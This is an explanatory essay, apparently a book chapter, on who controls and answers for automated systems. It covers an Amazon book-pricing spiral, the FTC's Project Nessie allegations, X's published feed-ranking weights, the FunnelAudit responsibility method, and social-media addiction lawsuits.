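Prices can also rise out of control when every program works as its owner intended. In 2011 a researcher in a Berkeley biology laboratory tried to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook on developmental biology. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen, the head of the laboratory, began checking the page and worked out what the two sellers were doing, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

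Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Profnath presumably wanted to be just barely the cheapest. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book. Because it had a far longer record of good reviews, it could list a copy at a higher price and, if anyone ordered one, buy profnath's and send that on. The 27 per cent margin would have covered the cost and left a profit.

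Each rule is reasonable alone. To see what they do together, follow bordeebook's price through one full round:

new price = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × old price ≈ 1.2684 × old price

After *n* rounds the price is the starting price multiplied by 1.2684ⁿ. It rises by almost 27 per cent a day and doubles about every three days. The dollar increase grows each day, and the process has no stable price. If bordeebook had started at $135, about what it charged after the episode ended, its price would have passed $23 million in 51 days.

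Eisen's figures fit the formula. On his second day of watching, both copies were priced at nearly $2.8 million, within $5,000 of each other, because profnath had just repriced. By the end of that day, bordeebook's price had risen to $3,536,675.57, 1.270589 times profnath's.

Prices rise if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, fall if it is below 1, and stay the same if it is exactly 1. If both sellers undercut each other by profnath's 0.17 per cent, the product is about 0.9966, and prices sink towards zero unless somebody has set a minimum. Fortune (2014) described the penny sales as a self-reinforcing downward loop of this kind. That may be right, but RepricerExpress had not confirmed any cause by the Sunday, and a loop would not explain why the traders' minimum prices failed to stop the fall.

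The book's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, still 1.27 times profnath's. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed.

Either seller could have ended the price rise alone by setting a maximum price, and it seems that one of them did. Each therefore had more control than a single map company trying to clear a street, even though neither chose a price of $23 million and the result looks like an effect that no single operator controls. An outsider with no access to either program also worked out both pricing rules to several decimal places by reloading a public web page. Nobody had to answer for the episode, and it is hard to see who would have demanded an explanation, since Eisen records no sale and used copies were still available for $35.54.

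He and his colleagues also noticed that anyone who can predict how a rival's program will respond to a price can exploit it, and they began thinking of ways to do so.

### "Hands off the Wheel"

The two booksellers seem to have stopped paying attention, whereas Amazon's retail division took people out of its decisions as a matter of policy, in a programme it called "Hands off the Wheel". The name is close to Dyson's wording.

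The programme changed the job of vendor managers, who decided what Amazon should stock, how much to order and what to pay suppliers. The Los Angeles Times (June 2018) carried a report, based on people familiar with the matter, that Amazon had begun several years earlier to move demand forecasting, ordering and price negotiation to algorithms. PYMNTS quoted Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, who recalled the company's reasoning that expensive employees were spending much of their time on work "that should really be automated". The journalist Alex Kantrowitz later described an internal presentation at which an employee said the staff were "working ourselves out of a job". The audience laughed, but the presenter eventually agreed that people would be less involved.

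Amazon automated some tasks more fully than others. Kantrowitz reports in TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters* that software came to assist with or fully handle forecasting, pricing, purchasing and inventory planning. Merchandising, marketing and negotiation were only "partially" automated, though suppliers seeking a deal now often used a computer portal instead of talking to a vendor manager. In an undated job advertisement, Amazon argued that people could never negotiate over tens of millions of products with tens of thousands of suppliers, and so machines should "make the actual decisions". Because a job advertisement describes what a team hopes to build, Kantrowitz's "partially" is the safer description of what Amazon had done.

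Staff could at first override the software's decisions. As the software proved reliable, Amazon discouraged them from doing so, according to PYMNTS. A vendor manager whose bosses disapproved of changes was close to being the rubber stamp Wagner describes, and blaming that manager for a bad order would make little sense. MIT Technology Review's *Amazon’s automation goes white collar* quotes a former Amazon executive, Neil Ackerman, who defended the policy by saying the algorithms were "smarter than any human". If he was right, most overrides would have made the orders worse, and Amazon had a good reason to discourage them.

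People still oversaw the system as a whole. For example, Amazon's forecasting tool repeatedly mispredicted demand for white socks, which should be easy to predict. A manager named Herbrich ordered a review of the data going into the tool. It found that Amazon had 58,000 colour categories, because each misspelling or odd spelling counted as a separate colour. Once staff standardised the colours, the forecasts returned to normal, TheWrap reported. The fix required someone to notice the poor results and have the authority to change the data, but nobody had to correct individual sock orders or understand how the tool produced each forecast.

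Amazon has said publicly that it meant the programme to automate tasks and free people to build new products, not to eliminate jobs. Many vendor managers did move to other roles in the company. Nearly everything outsiders know about the programme, including how staff used their power to override it, comes from such company statements and from the recollections of current and former employees.

On that evidence, Amazon's management set the goals, could measure the results and could change the system, while the employees closest to the orders had less and less say. When an order went badly, managers answered to their own superiors, whom Bovens counts as a forum. Suppliers were worse off, because they had once been able to dispute an offer with a vendor manager who knew the product, while a portal displays at most the reasons its designers wrote into it. But a retailer has no general duty to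 explain to a supplier why it won't buy more of a product, and it had none when people placed the orders.

### What the US government alleges about Project Nessie

In September 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, and a group of states sued Amazon. They mainly allege that Amazon stopped rivals from competing on price and pushed traders into using its warehouses. A separate claim concerns Project Nessie, a program that set prices for goods that Amazon itself sold. The description below comes from the version of the FTC's *Complaint* (2023) published that November, and no court has yet tested it at trial.

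The FTC alleges that Amazon's ordinary pricing software never moved first. It copied other stores' price changes to the penny, both up and down, so that a rival who cut a price gained no customers by it. Nessie departed from this pattern in four steps:

1. In the early 2010s Amazon tested whether other stores' pricing programs followed its own increases, and found that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price".
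2. For each product, Nessie predicted how likely the store with the lowest price was to follow an increase.
3. Where that was likely enough, Amazon raised its price.
4. Once the other store had followed, Amazon kept the higher price.

Other stores often took time to follow Amazon's price increases, and some never did, which left Amazon more expensive than a competitor for a time. Amazon allegedly accepted this risk as long as others followed at least 20 per cent of the time. Such a low threshold can make sense because a failed increase loses some sales only until Amazon reverses it, while one that others match adds profit to every later sale.

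Eisen had watched bordeebook's software follow a competitor's price upwards with no limit. The FTC alleges that Amazon sought out programs that also followed price increases and made money from them. The FTC does not claim that Amazon and the other stores had an agreement, so the alleged scheme resembles tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high by reacting to each other. The FTC calls it an unfair method of competition.

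Most of the sums the FTC cites in its complaint are Amazon's own estimates. Nessie reduced the number of items Amazon sold but raised its profit on the rest by $334 million in 2018 and by more than $1 billion from 2016 to 2018. In April 2018 alone, Amazon used it to price more than 8 million items that customers bought for almost $194 million in total. The FTC says shoppers probably overpaid by much more than Amazon gained, because they also paid higher prices at other stores that followed Amazon's increases.

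The FTC's allegation that Amazon switched Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019 bears most directly on control. The FTC says Amazon usually ran the program around the clock, but paused it for the Christmas season and for Prime Day, its annual sale, "because of increased media focus and customer traffic". In January 2017, after one such pause, Amazon allegedly applied Nessie to twice as many products to recover the profit it had missed. Later that year, it allegedly expanded the program's use again to help fill a projected $450 million shortfall in operating profit.

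Amazon paused Nessie in 2019. The FTC says it did so because regulators had begun to investigate. In January 2022, with inflation threatening profits, Doug Herrington, the head of Amazon's stores, allegedly asked about turning on "our old friend Nessie, perhaps with some new targeting logic".

### Amazon's account

Amazon says the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" its Nessie pricing tool. In Search Engine Land's *Amazon’s ‘secret ad pricing scheme’ revealed in previously redacted documents*, Amazon spokesman Tim Doyle says that matching other stores' prices sometimes drove a price so low that it was "unsustainable", and that Nessie was an attempt to prevent this. He says the tool ran for a few years on some products, "didn't work as intended", and was scrapped several years before the lawsuit.

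The problem Doyle describes is real. When stores automatically match or undercut each other, their prices can fall round after round, much as the booksellers' prices rose. A program that breaks this cycle therefore has an innocent use.

But the two accounts are hard to reconcile. The FTC says Amazon used Nessie on products it was already selling at a profit, where one would not expect unsustainable prices, although a price can cover the cost of a product and still be too low to support the rest of the business. The FTC also quotes Amazon as calling the project "an incredible success". Both descriptions of the result could be true if a tool designed to stop prices from collapsing turned out to be better at raising them. Amazon could also have scrapped the program and later thought about reviving it, so much depends on what Herrington's question led to.

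On either account, though, Amazon chose the program's purpose, decided which products it covered and ended its use. A judge could accept all of Doyle's statement and still find that Nessie had an operator. The other stores also had some control, because they had chosen to let software follow Amazon's prices and any of them could have limited how far it followed them.

Shoppers had little chance of finding out, because nobody can tell from a price on a screen whether it came from a competitor's discount or a prediction about that competitor. The FTC also alleges that Amazon limited and rotated the affected products to reduce the risk of a backlash. Eisen could work out the booksellers' rules because they applied the same two multipliers to one book every day. Amazon, unlike shoppers, allegedly knew that Nessie had made nearly $57 million in extra profit from books alone in 2018.

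### Where the case stands

Amazon tried early on to have the Nessie claim dismissed. The FTC replied in February 2024 that Amazon had recently considered reactivating the program, Bloomberg Law (2024) reported. The alleged switching therefore also matters legally. The FTC is asking the court to undo and prevent unfair conduct, and an order is easier to justify against a program that could return than against one that has been permanently shut down.

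Later in 2024 Judge John Chun, of the federal court in Seattle, let the FTC's whole case proceed and dismissed several of the states' claims. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true, because at that stage a judge decides only whether they would break the law if true. In *Much Ado About Nothing* (2024), ITIF, a think tank critical of the lawsuit, complained that he had largely repeated the FTC's allegations without engaging with them. Chun also decided to consider liability first and remedies separately, according to Tech Policy Press. In March 2025 he permanently dismissed the claims that New Jersey and Pennsylvania had brought under their own laws over what Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc* (2023) calls the "price hike project". That ruling left the FTC's own claim in place.

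The pre-trial process has forced Amazon to disclose some of what it knew. In July 2026 a judge ordered it to give the FTC several documents that it had claimed were confidential legal advice, and to check the rest again (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon Ordered To Give FTC Docs It Claimed Were Privileged*).

On 16 October 2026 Amazon asked the court to remove the Nessie claim and the claims about its warehouses (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). The FTC wants to narrow one of Amazon's defences. Each side opposed the other's request in filings in late November (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*). If the judge grants Amazon's request, the trial could go ahead without the judge deciding what Nessie was for.

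The FTC's antitrust trial against Amazon is scheduled to start in late March 2027, according to *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* (Koenig, 2026). Amazon asked for a delay because it also faces a separate trial in California, but the judge refused on 9 October. He will decide the case without a jury. On 4 December, he heard economists for the two sides disagree about the effects of Amazon's pricing policies, according to *Amazon Hearing Spotlights Economics Of FTC's Antitrust Suit* (Riley, 2026).

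Amazon faces a forum in Bovens's sense. If the Nessie claim survives, the court will hear the evidence seven or eight years after Amazon stopped using the program.

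## Who decides what a social media feed shows

Outsiders learned the details of Project Nessie through a lawsuit, but X (formerly Twitter) has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, which users see by default when they open the app. Outsiders can use this code to go through the feed step by step and separate what people at X decide from what is determined by a machine-learning model.

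### What X discloses and withholds

Twitter first released ranking code in 2023, but CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* pointed out that key parameters were missing. In January 2026 X published a redesigned system. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* criticized the release for leaving out the weights, the numbers that set how much each kind of reaction counts. A reader could see that a block counted against a post, but not how heavily. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) said the release was little use to anyone trying to understand how X works.

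On 13 August 2026 X filled much of that gap with a new release. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), it contains the weights in use, the rules that filter posts, code for scoring spam, and the code that trains and runs the ranking model. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reported that outside researchers saw the code early and were able to train and run the scoring system.

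When X published its ranking algorithm, it held back the systems that use Grok, an AI model, to predict whether a post breaks X's rules. X said spammers and other bad actors could exploit the details, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, also lists the ranking model's trained parameters, the advertising auction and several cut-off values as omitted. So an outsider can read X's formula but can't calculate the score a particular post received for a particular user.

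In July Elon Musk, who controls X, promised to publish the whole codebase without exception after a security review. He also said he would invite outsiders to check that the running system matches it, as TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported. The Grok systems are one exception so far. The promised check matters more than that omission, because until an independent party does it, readers have only X's word that it runs the code it published. The account below assumes that it does.

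### Finding posts and predicting reactions

When a user opens the feed, X's software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. The documentation for the code, xAI's *x-algorithm*, lists two main sources. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix searches posts from everyone else. Phoenix represents the user and each post as lists of numbers learned in training, then fetches the posts that look promising for that user. The user's list reflects recent activity and a longer-lasting profile, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August release whose author used AI to trace the code.

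People at X choose the sources of posts, how many posts each source may supply and how old a post may be. Users can also exclude posts by blocking accounts or muting words. Within those limits, the model learns which posts to fetch from accounts a user doesn't follow, and nobody at X picks those posts.

A ranking model, also part of Phoenix, then predicts what the user would do with each candidate. It makes about sixty predictions per post, including whether the user will like it, reply to it, copy its link, follow its author or report it, and how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. In the 2023 system, engineers defined hundreds of features by hand, such as whether a post contained an image. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes X's engineers as saying they have since removed "every single hand-engineered feature". The model now works from the user's history of likes,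 replies and shares.

This part of the feed best fits Matthias's description of a learning machine. Nobody at X decided that a certain user will probably reply to posts about football, but people did choose which actions to predict. A model can predict replies well without estimating whether a post is true or whether the user will be glad to have read it.

Engineers also designed the ranking model to score each post independently of the other candidates, which should make the score easier to explain afterwards. This design lets X store scored posts for three minutes and reuse them, so a quick refresh can show much the same feed.

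### How the weights choose between two posts

The software turns the predictions into a single number:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The model supplies the probabilities, and people at X set the weights. Antipov lists these among others:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a private message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
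| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Open an outside link | 0.2 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

A small example shows how much depends on them. Suppose post A has a 0.10 chance of getting a like from a certain user and a 0.01 chance of getting a reply. Post B has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a reply. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, B wins:

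- A: 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20
- B: 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.34

If a reply has a weight of only 2, A comes first, with 0.12 to B's 0.10. The predictions are the same in both cases, and the order flips at the point where a reply counts for three times as much as a like. Someone chose the weights that determine this order, though no one picked either post. On X, a reply currently counts for ten times as much as a like, so B would come first, with 0.17 to A's 0.10.

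In August, people began to claim that one report cancels 468 likes, because a report has a weight of -234 and a like has a weight of 0.5. X's developers added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct this. The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that this viewer will like or report the post, not by the number of likes or reports the post has already received. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so the report term subtracts less than 0.234 for every 0.5 that the like term adds.

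However, a small chance of a report can change which post ranks higher for one viewer. If the model predicts a 0.0003 chance of a report for B and none for A, B's score drops by 0.07, to just below A's.

Each weight therefore partly corrects for how rare an action is and only partly reflects how much X values it, so the table is hard to read as a statement of the company's priorities. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* offers a second explanation for the low weight on likes, which is that a like takes one tap while sharing a post takes more effort. Both are reasons a person might have for choosing a number, but a model that predicts reactions doesn't need either to make its predictions.

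The weights also change. In the 2023 code a reply was worth 27 reposts, according to CSMaP, and now it is worth five. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the systems make their predictions differently, but X's staff set both. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted in 2023 that platforms often adjust such weights. Twitter had by then already updated its file once since publishing it.

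The public sometimes learns who announced a change. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, described a "small tweak" to favour mutuals, meaning people who follow each other (Engadget, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). The published code contains such a bonus, which raises the weight on the predicted reply from 5 to 20 when a mutual writes an original post. If post A came from a mutual and post B did not, A's score would rise from 0.10 to 0.25 and A would overtake B, although neither post had changed.

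### Adjustments and filters

After adding up a post's score, the software applies several rules that people wrote. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, a third about 44 per cent, a fourth 34 per cent and later ones at least 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75 per cent, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. The software can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th or 16th place. Another rule trades some of the score for variety, so that similar posts don't appear close together.

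This stage selects 50 of the few thousand candidates, and 35 are shown to the user. The extra posts allow for removals by a separate system that checks whether X may show each post at all. This system can allow a post, put it behind a warning or drop it. It is much stricter with posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and 26 of its checks apply only to those posts.

One of the stricter checks uses a spam detector tuned to catch as much spam as possible, so it also flags more innocent posts. X accepts those mistakes for recommended posts but not for posts from people the user follows. Somebody has decided who will bear the errors, as the designers of Matthias's cancer program did, and here it is mostly authors trying to reach people who don't know them yet.

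Users have long suspected X of "shadow banning", or quietly limiting how many people see their posts, and X has denied it. The code shows that a labelled post can remain visible to followers while it disappears from recommendations, which would look much like shadow banning to the person who posted it. X has begun testing a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels on their accounts and posts over the past month. This gives them more information than Amazon's shoppers had. But a label records only a judgement, and the parts X withheld include the Grok systems that help to make such judgements.

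Some of the rules for X's feed come from legislatures. One filter removes certain posts from recommendations during Brazil's 2026 elections, and X's engineers quoted the relevant Brazilian statute in a code comment above it.

### Deciding which version to keep

Platforms commonly choose between versions of a feed by live experiment. They give a new version to a random group of users, leave another group on the old one and compare what the two groups do. X's code supports such experiments. It can sort every pairing of a post and a viewer into one of 100 fixed groups and withhold a set percentage of those pairings, though the default is currently zero. Some settings for little-known authors also depend on a user's experimental group.

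People choose what counts as better in such a test and how long to wait for the result. Their role can be easy to miss because users' behaviour then determines which version does better. A change that raises the number of replies over two weeks may also drive people away over a year, which a two-week test won't detect. The published weights also don't show what result X requires before it keeps a change.

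In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges among friends and family. Internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 showed that the feed's ranking system gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like, and a substantial comment even more. Facebook's own researchers warned that these weights rewarded outrage, because angry posts drew comments. The company later reduced the weight of the angry emoji in stages, reaching zero in 2020.

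Facebook may not have foreseen the outrage, but its staff had chosen the points, detected the effect and could change it, though they were slow to do so.

### What changing the feed does to people

X lets users choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow. This choice also allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) to experiment on the live platform independently of the company. They randomly assigned 4,965 active users in the United States to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023. Some participants had previously used "For You" and others the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

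X users who moved from the chronological feed to "For You" became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise policy issues that Republicans favour, according to a summary by Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology. Moving the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after it was switched off. X could switch off the algorithm for a user instantly, but that would not undo what it had already done, much as Amazon could not recall goods that had left the warehouse.

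The study does not show that anyone at X intended the shift. It also tested the 2023 system, which X has since replaced, so its results don't establish how large the effect would be today.

A more recent study, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, examined what the feed selects. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the study found that the algorithm wrongly treats outrage as interest. This could happen because the published formula counts a reply whether it is furious or delighted. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that users who called themselves Democrats got more ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger, though the exact reason was unclear.

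The political scientist Kevin Munger doubts that the algorithm deserves this much attention. In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, he objects to the popular theory that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers down a "rabbit hole" into extremism. He discusses a *New York Times* podcast about Caleb, a young man who moved to the far right after YouTube recommended a video by a popular commentator. Munger asks how different the algorithm would have had to be to prevent this. He thinks Caleb would probably have come across the commentator anyway, because he was so popular, and could then have watched the rest of his videos in order of view count.

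Munger prefers to explain YouTube's politics by supply and demand. YouTube made it cheap to publish political video, and people who drive or work in warehouses can listen for hours when they could not read. He estimates that from about 2013 to 2017, English-language YouTube had plenty of far-right videos in the style that people like Caleb enjoyed and hardly any left-wing ones. Any system that matched viewers with what they liked would have led them to far-right videos. Caleb later changed his mind again after watching left-wing videos in the same style.

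Munger adds that critics who describe the algorithm as all-powerful are doing the company's advertising. When an interviewer said that humans "tinker" with the recommendations, Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, interrupted to say she hoped they did more than that. Munger reads her answer as a boast about the technology, but it also suggests that people were in control of the recommendations.

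The experiment on X is partly evidence against Munger, because changing the feed affected political attitudes even though the supply of posts on the platform stayed constant. It also partly supports him. After the algorithm was turned off, people kept following the accounts they had found, so their own choices sustained the effect. The shift of 4.7 points is also far from the total capture that the rabbit-hole theory implies. Munger makes an exception for TikTok, where he thinks the algorithm is central because it speeds up the feedback between creators and viewers. X's "For You" feed, which searches strangers' posts for every user, may have moved somewhat in that direction since he wrote.

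If he is right about YouTube, the company is responsible for less of what happened to Caleb, but it still had to choose what to recommend.

### What the companies don't know

People inside these companies lack important knowledge about their own systems. Hodson reported that Google's engineers had not measured how much of search was personalised until Hannak did. Bier explained his tweak by saying that X's algorithm had lacked anything to bring friends' replies forward, and that the reply section had come to feel "like a battleground" with strangers. Musk said of the January release that "the algorithm is dumb and needs massive improvements". X knew every weight in the formula but had to see the results to learn their combined effect. Companies have less excuse for such ignorance once users have complained or researchers have published a measurement.

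Adding human reviewers is a common answer, but Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025) warn in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* that reviewers can fail too. The paper cites research in which human overseers of automated decisions intervened correctly only about half the time, mainly because they put their organisation's goals ahead of principles of responsible AI. In a recommender system, people often check the data at an early stage. A small error there can lead to slightly worse recommendations, which produce worse data, and by the time anyone notices a problem its origin is hard to find.

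Where a company puts its reviewers and tools also affects what a feed shows. Kennedy and colleagues quote an outside assessment of Meta's work in Israel and Palestine, which found that Meta's software flagged potentially rule-breaking posts in Arabic at a much higher rate than posts in Hebrew. A likely reason was that Meta had a detector for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Individual moderators could not have corrected that by judging posts more carefully.

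Their three-page position paper has no experiment of its own, and the figure of one half comes from other kinds of decision. It is still consistent with Wagner's account of people who approve whatever the software suggests. Someone who reviews single posts at X would in any case have little influence over the feed, because other people in the company control the weights and rules that shape it.

### Tracing a recommendation to a component

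Suppose a forum wants to know why one item did not appear in one user's feed. Several programs select candidate items, others combine and rank them, and each program may belong to a different team, so the problem of many hands arises within a single piece of software. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FunnelAudit*, propose a way to trace such an outcome to a component with a registered owner.

The audit begins with what they call an accountability contract. In it, the forum specifies:

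- the event in dispute, such as the absence of a film from one user's top ten;
- the controls under review, meaning components that someone can switch, and the owner of each;
- the one alternative setting the audit may try for each control;
- the later stages that it must run again after a change.

The software then runs the recommender under every permitted combination of settings and records whether the item appears. It must rerun the later stages because a change in an earlier stage alters which items the ranker can choose from.

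The obvious test would be to switch off one component and see whether the result changes. It fails when components duplicate each other's work. If either of two components would keep an item on the list, removing one alone changes nothing, and the test clears both. FunnelAudit therefore looks for a set of other changes that leave the result as it was but make the component decisive. If the smallest such set contains *k* changes, the component's degree of responsibility is

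ρ = 1 / (1 + k)

A component that is decisive on its own has k = 0 and ρ = 1. If no such set exists, its degree is 0.

In one of the paper's examples, the film *Mary Poppins* misses a user's top ten. Nine programs, called routes, each nominate up to 200 films. The system merges their lists, keeps 200 films and ranks them, which puts *Mary Poppins* 15th. The audit examines a route that never nominated the film. Switching off that route alone changes nothing, and neither does switching off three other routes without it. Switching off all four moves *Mary Poppins* up to sixth, because the audited route had been supporting competing films. The route's degree of responsibility is 1/4, because three other changes were needed before switching it off made a difference.

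Li and colleagues tested the method on 258,809 cases built from film ratings, beauty-product reviews and online purchases. They compared three ways of combining the routes' suggestions:

| Finding | Range across the tests |
|---|---|
| Cases with at least one responsible component | 4.24–16.24% |
| Findings of responsibility that required other changes first | 92.55–99.64% |
| Findings that the one-at-a-time test caught | 0.36–7.45% |

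In the great majority of cases, no permitted combination of changes altered the result, so the explanation had to lie outside the components under review, for instance in the ranker, which the audit reran but did not examine. Even an audit that works perfectly will usually leave a complaint unanswered if it is limited to the routes.

A high share of the findings required other changes as well, which shows that the one-at-a-time test misses a lot, as Li and colleagues say. But this can also count against the method, because a user who asks why a film was missing may find it strange to hear that changing the responsible component alone would have made no difference. The degree of responsibility helps here, because the forum can concentrate on components with high scores.

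The results also depend heavily on how the system worked at the time. Different ways of combining suggestions changed the displayed outcomes in at most 2.39 per cent of cases. Yet for items that both versions left out, 21 to 54 per cent of the routes identified as responsible in either version's audit appeared in only one of the two audits. A company that changes its weights often would have to keep a record of every version for an audit like this to mean anything.

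Li and colleagues state explicitly that FunnelAudit does not assign moral or legal blame. It can show that a setting made a difference, given the controls and alternatives the forum chose to consider, but not whether the owner could have foreseen the outcome, had a duty to prevent it or had a good reason for the setting. In the *Mary Poppins* case, the team behind the route had presumably done nothing wrong by recommending other films. The tests also had no real team to question, because public data don't record who owns a component, so the researchers assigned owner roles themselves.

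The audit is also limited by scale, since nine controls require 512 runs for each request and each further control doubles the number. Li and colleagues don't claim that they could test every setting of a commercial feed this way. A forum would also need X's trained parameters and the user's history, neither of which is in the published code. It could use the method on X only if the company cooperated or a law compelled access, such as the EU's requirement that the largest platforms submit to audits.

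## Lawsuits over harm from social media feeds

An outside auditor of a feed would need the company's cooperation, which a court can compel. Judges can order a company to hand over documents, and lawyers can question its executives under oath. In the United States, though, many lawsuits over feeds have ended before that stage because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996.

### Why plaintiffs sue over design

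Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a newspaper prints a defamatory letter, both the newspaper and the letter's author can owe damages. If the same words appear on a social network, the victim can sue the author but generally not the network. Congress was responding to a 1995 New York ruling that the online service Prodigy was a publisher because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a service could reduce its legal risk by not moderating.

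Federal appeals courts disagree about whether choosing which posts to promote is part of publishing them. Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* describes M.P. v. Meta, in which the plaintiffs alleged that Facebook's recommendations had radicalised a mass shooter. The Fourth Circuit accepted that Facebook "directs that content to likely receptive users to maximize Facebook's profits". It still held that Section 230 barred the claims, because recommending a group to a user is an editorial act even when automated. The judges said any change was "a question for Congress, not for judges". The Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in a 2024 case against TikTok, reasoning that a platform's recommendations are its own speech.

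Companies usually raise Section 230 before the two sides exchange evidence. If the judge agrees that it bars the claims, the plaintiffs never see internal documents or question engineers. The law therefore affects accountability in Bovens's sense as well as liability, because a forum that dismisses a case at this stage cannot ask the company to explain itself.

Plaintiffs have responded by looking for harms they can describe without relying on anyone's post. An early success was Lemmon v. Snap, brought by parents of young men who died in a high-speed car crash. The parents argued that a Snapchat filter showing how fast the user was moving encouraged reckless driving. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the suit proceed because the filter could be dangerous whatever message a user sent with it.

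Later plaintiffs make a similar argument about addiction. They say that features such as endless scrolling keep children on an app compulsively, and that the company that builds them should be liable, as the maker of any other product would be. On 10 April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts unanimously allowed the state's lawsuit against Meta to proceed. According to Mondaq's *Commonwealth v. Meta*, it was the first state high court to decide the question against a platform on a full appellate record. In August, an appeals court ruled that more than 3,000 lawsuits over addictive design could proceed against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat despite their Section 230 defence (Mion, 2026, *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits*).

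These rulings mostly decide who gets a trial. They don't establish that the features harmed anyone.

### The K.G.M. verdict

K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube was a bellwether, a test case that helps lawyers judge the prospects of many similar claims. The plaintiff, a young woman from California, said that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that compulsive use damaged her mental health. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial.

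On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their services negligently and had failed to warn of the danger. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. The jury put 70 per cent of the fault on Meta and 30 per cent on YouTube and split both sums accordingly, so Meta owed $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million.

Her lawyers concentrated on features that work in the same way whatever the user is watching:

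- feeds that never reach an end;
- videos that start playing by themselves;
- notifications that call people back to the app;
- filters that alter a person's face in photographs.

The judge told jurors not to count the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen against the companies.

The trial also produced evidence about who had chosen the goals. Jurors saw emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out aims for increasing the time people spent on its services. He testified that the company had since changed its approach. Jurors also heard that he had allowed face-altering filters on Instagram despite warnings that they could harm girls, a decision he defended as a matter of free expression. Zuckerberg, not a learning system, had set the time targets and allowed the filters, so he could explain both decisions and the jury could find his explanations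 inadequate.

Meta has asked the judge to throw out the verdict. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports Meta's argument that Section 230 entitles it to a complete victory because K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms. Meta is right that people wouldn't scroll for hours without content. But a child may watch the same videos for less time if they don't start automatically, and a platform can measure the difference in a live experiment. If autoplay adds to the time, the company has contributed something that the people who made the videos did not.

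It is harder to show that the extra time caused the illness. Masnick and Bode, in *addiction*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, point out that K.G.M. had also suffered real trauma at the hands of her mother. Under California law, the jury had to find only that the apps were a substantial factor, not that they were the sole or main cause. That standard suits a harm with several causes, but jurors must still separate a feature's effect from that of a difficult childhood in one person, and no experiment can help them do it. A second teenager, known as R.K.C., dropped his case in July, shortly before trial. He had been required to disclose that he once asked ChatGPT what his father meant by saying the lawsuit would make him a million dollars. His motives, or his father's, don't bear on whether K.G.M. was harmed, but they are a reason not to treat the thousands of pending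 claims as proven injuries.

Some critics of Meta also dislike the verdicts. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" that put growth ahead of its users' safety, but cautions people who are celebrating its defeat. Someone who thinks Meta chose badly can still fear a rule that would let juries treat any popular way of presenting speech as a defective product.

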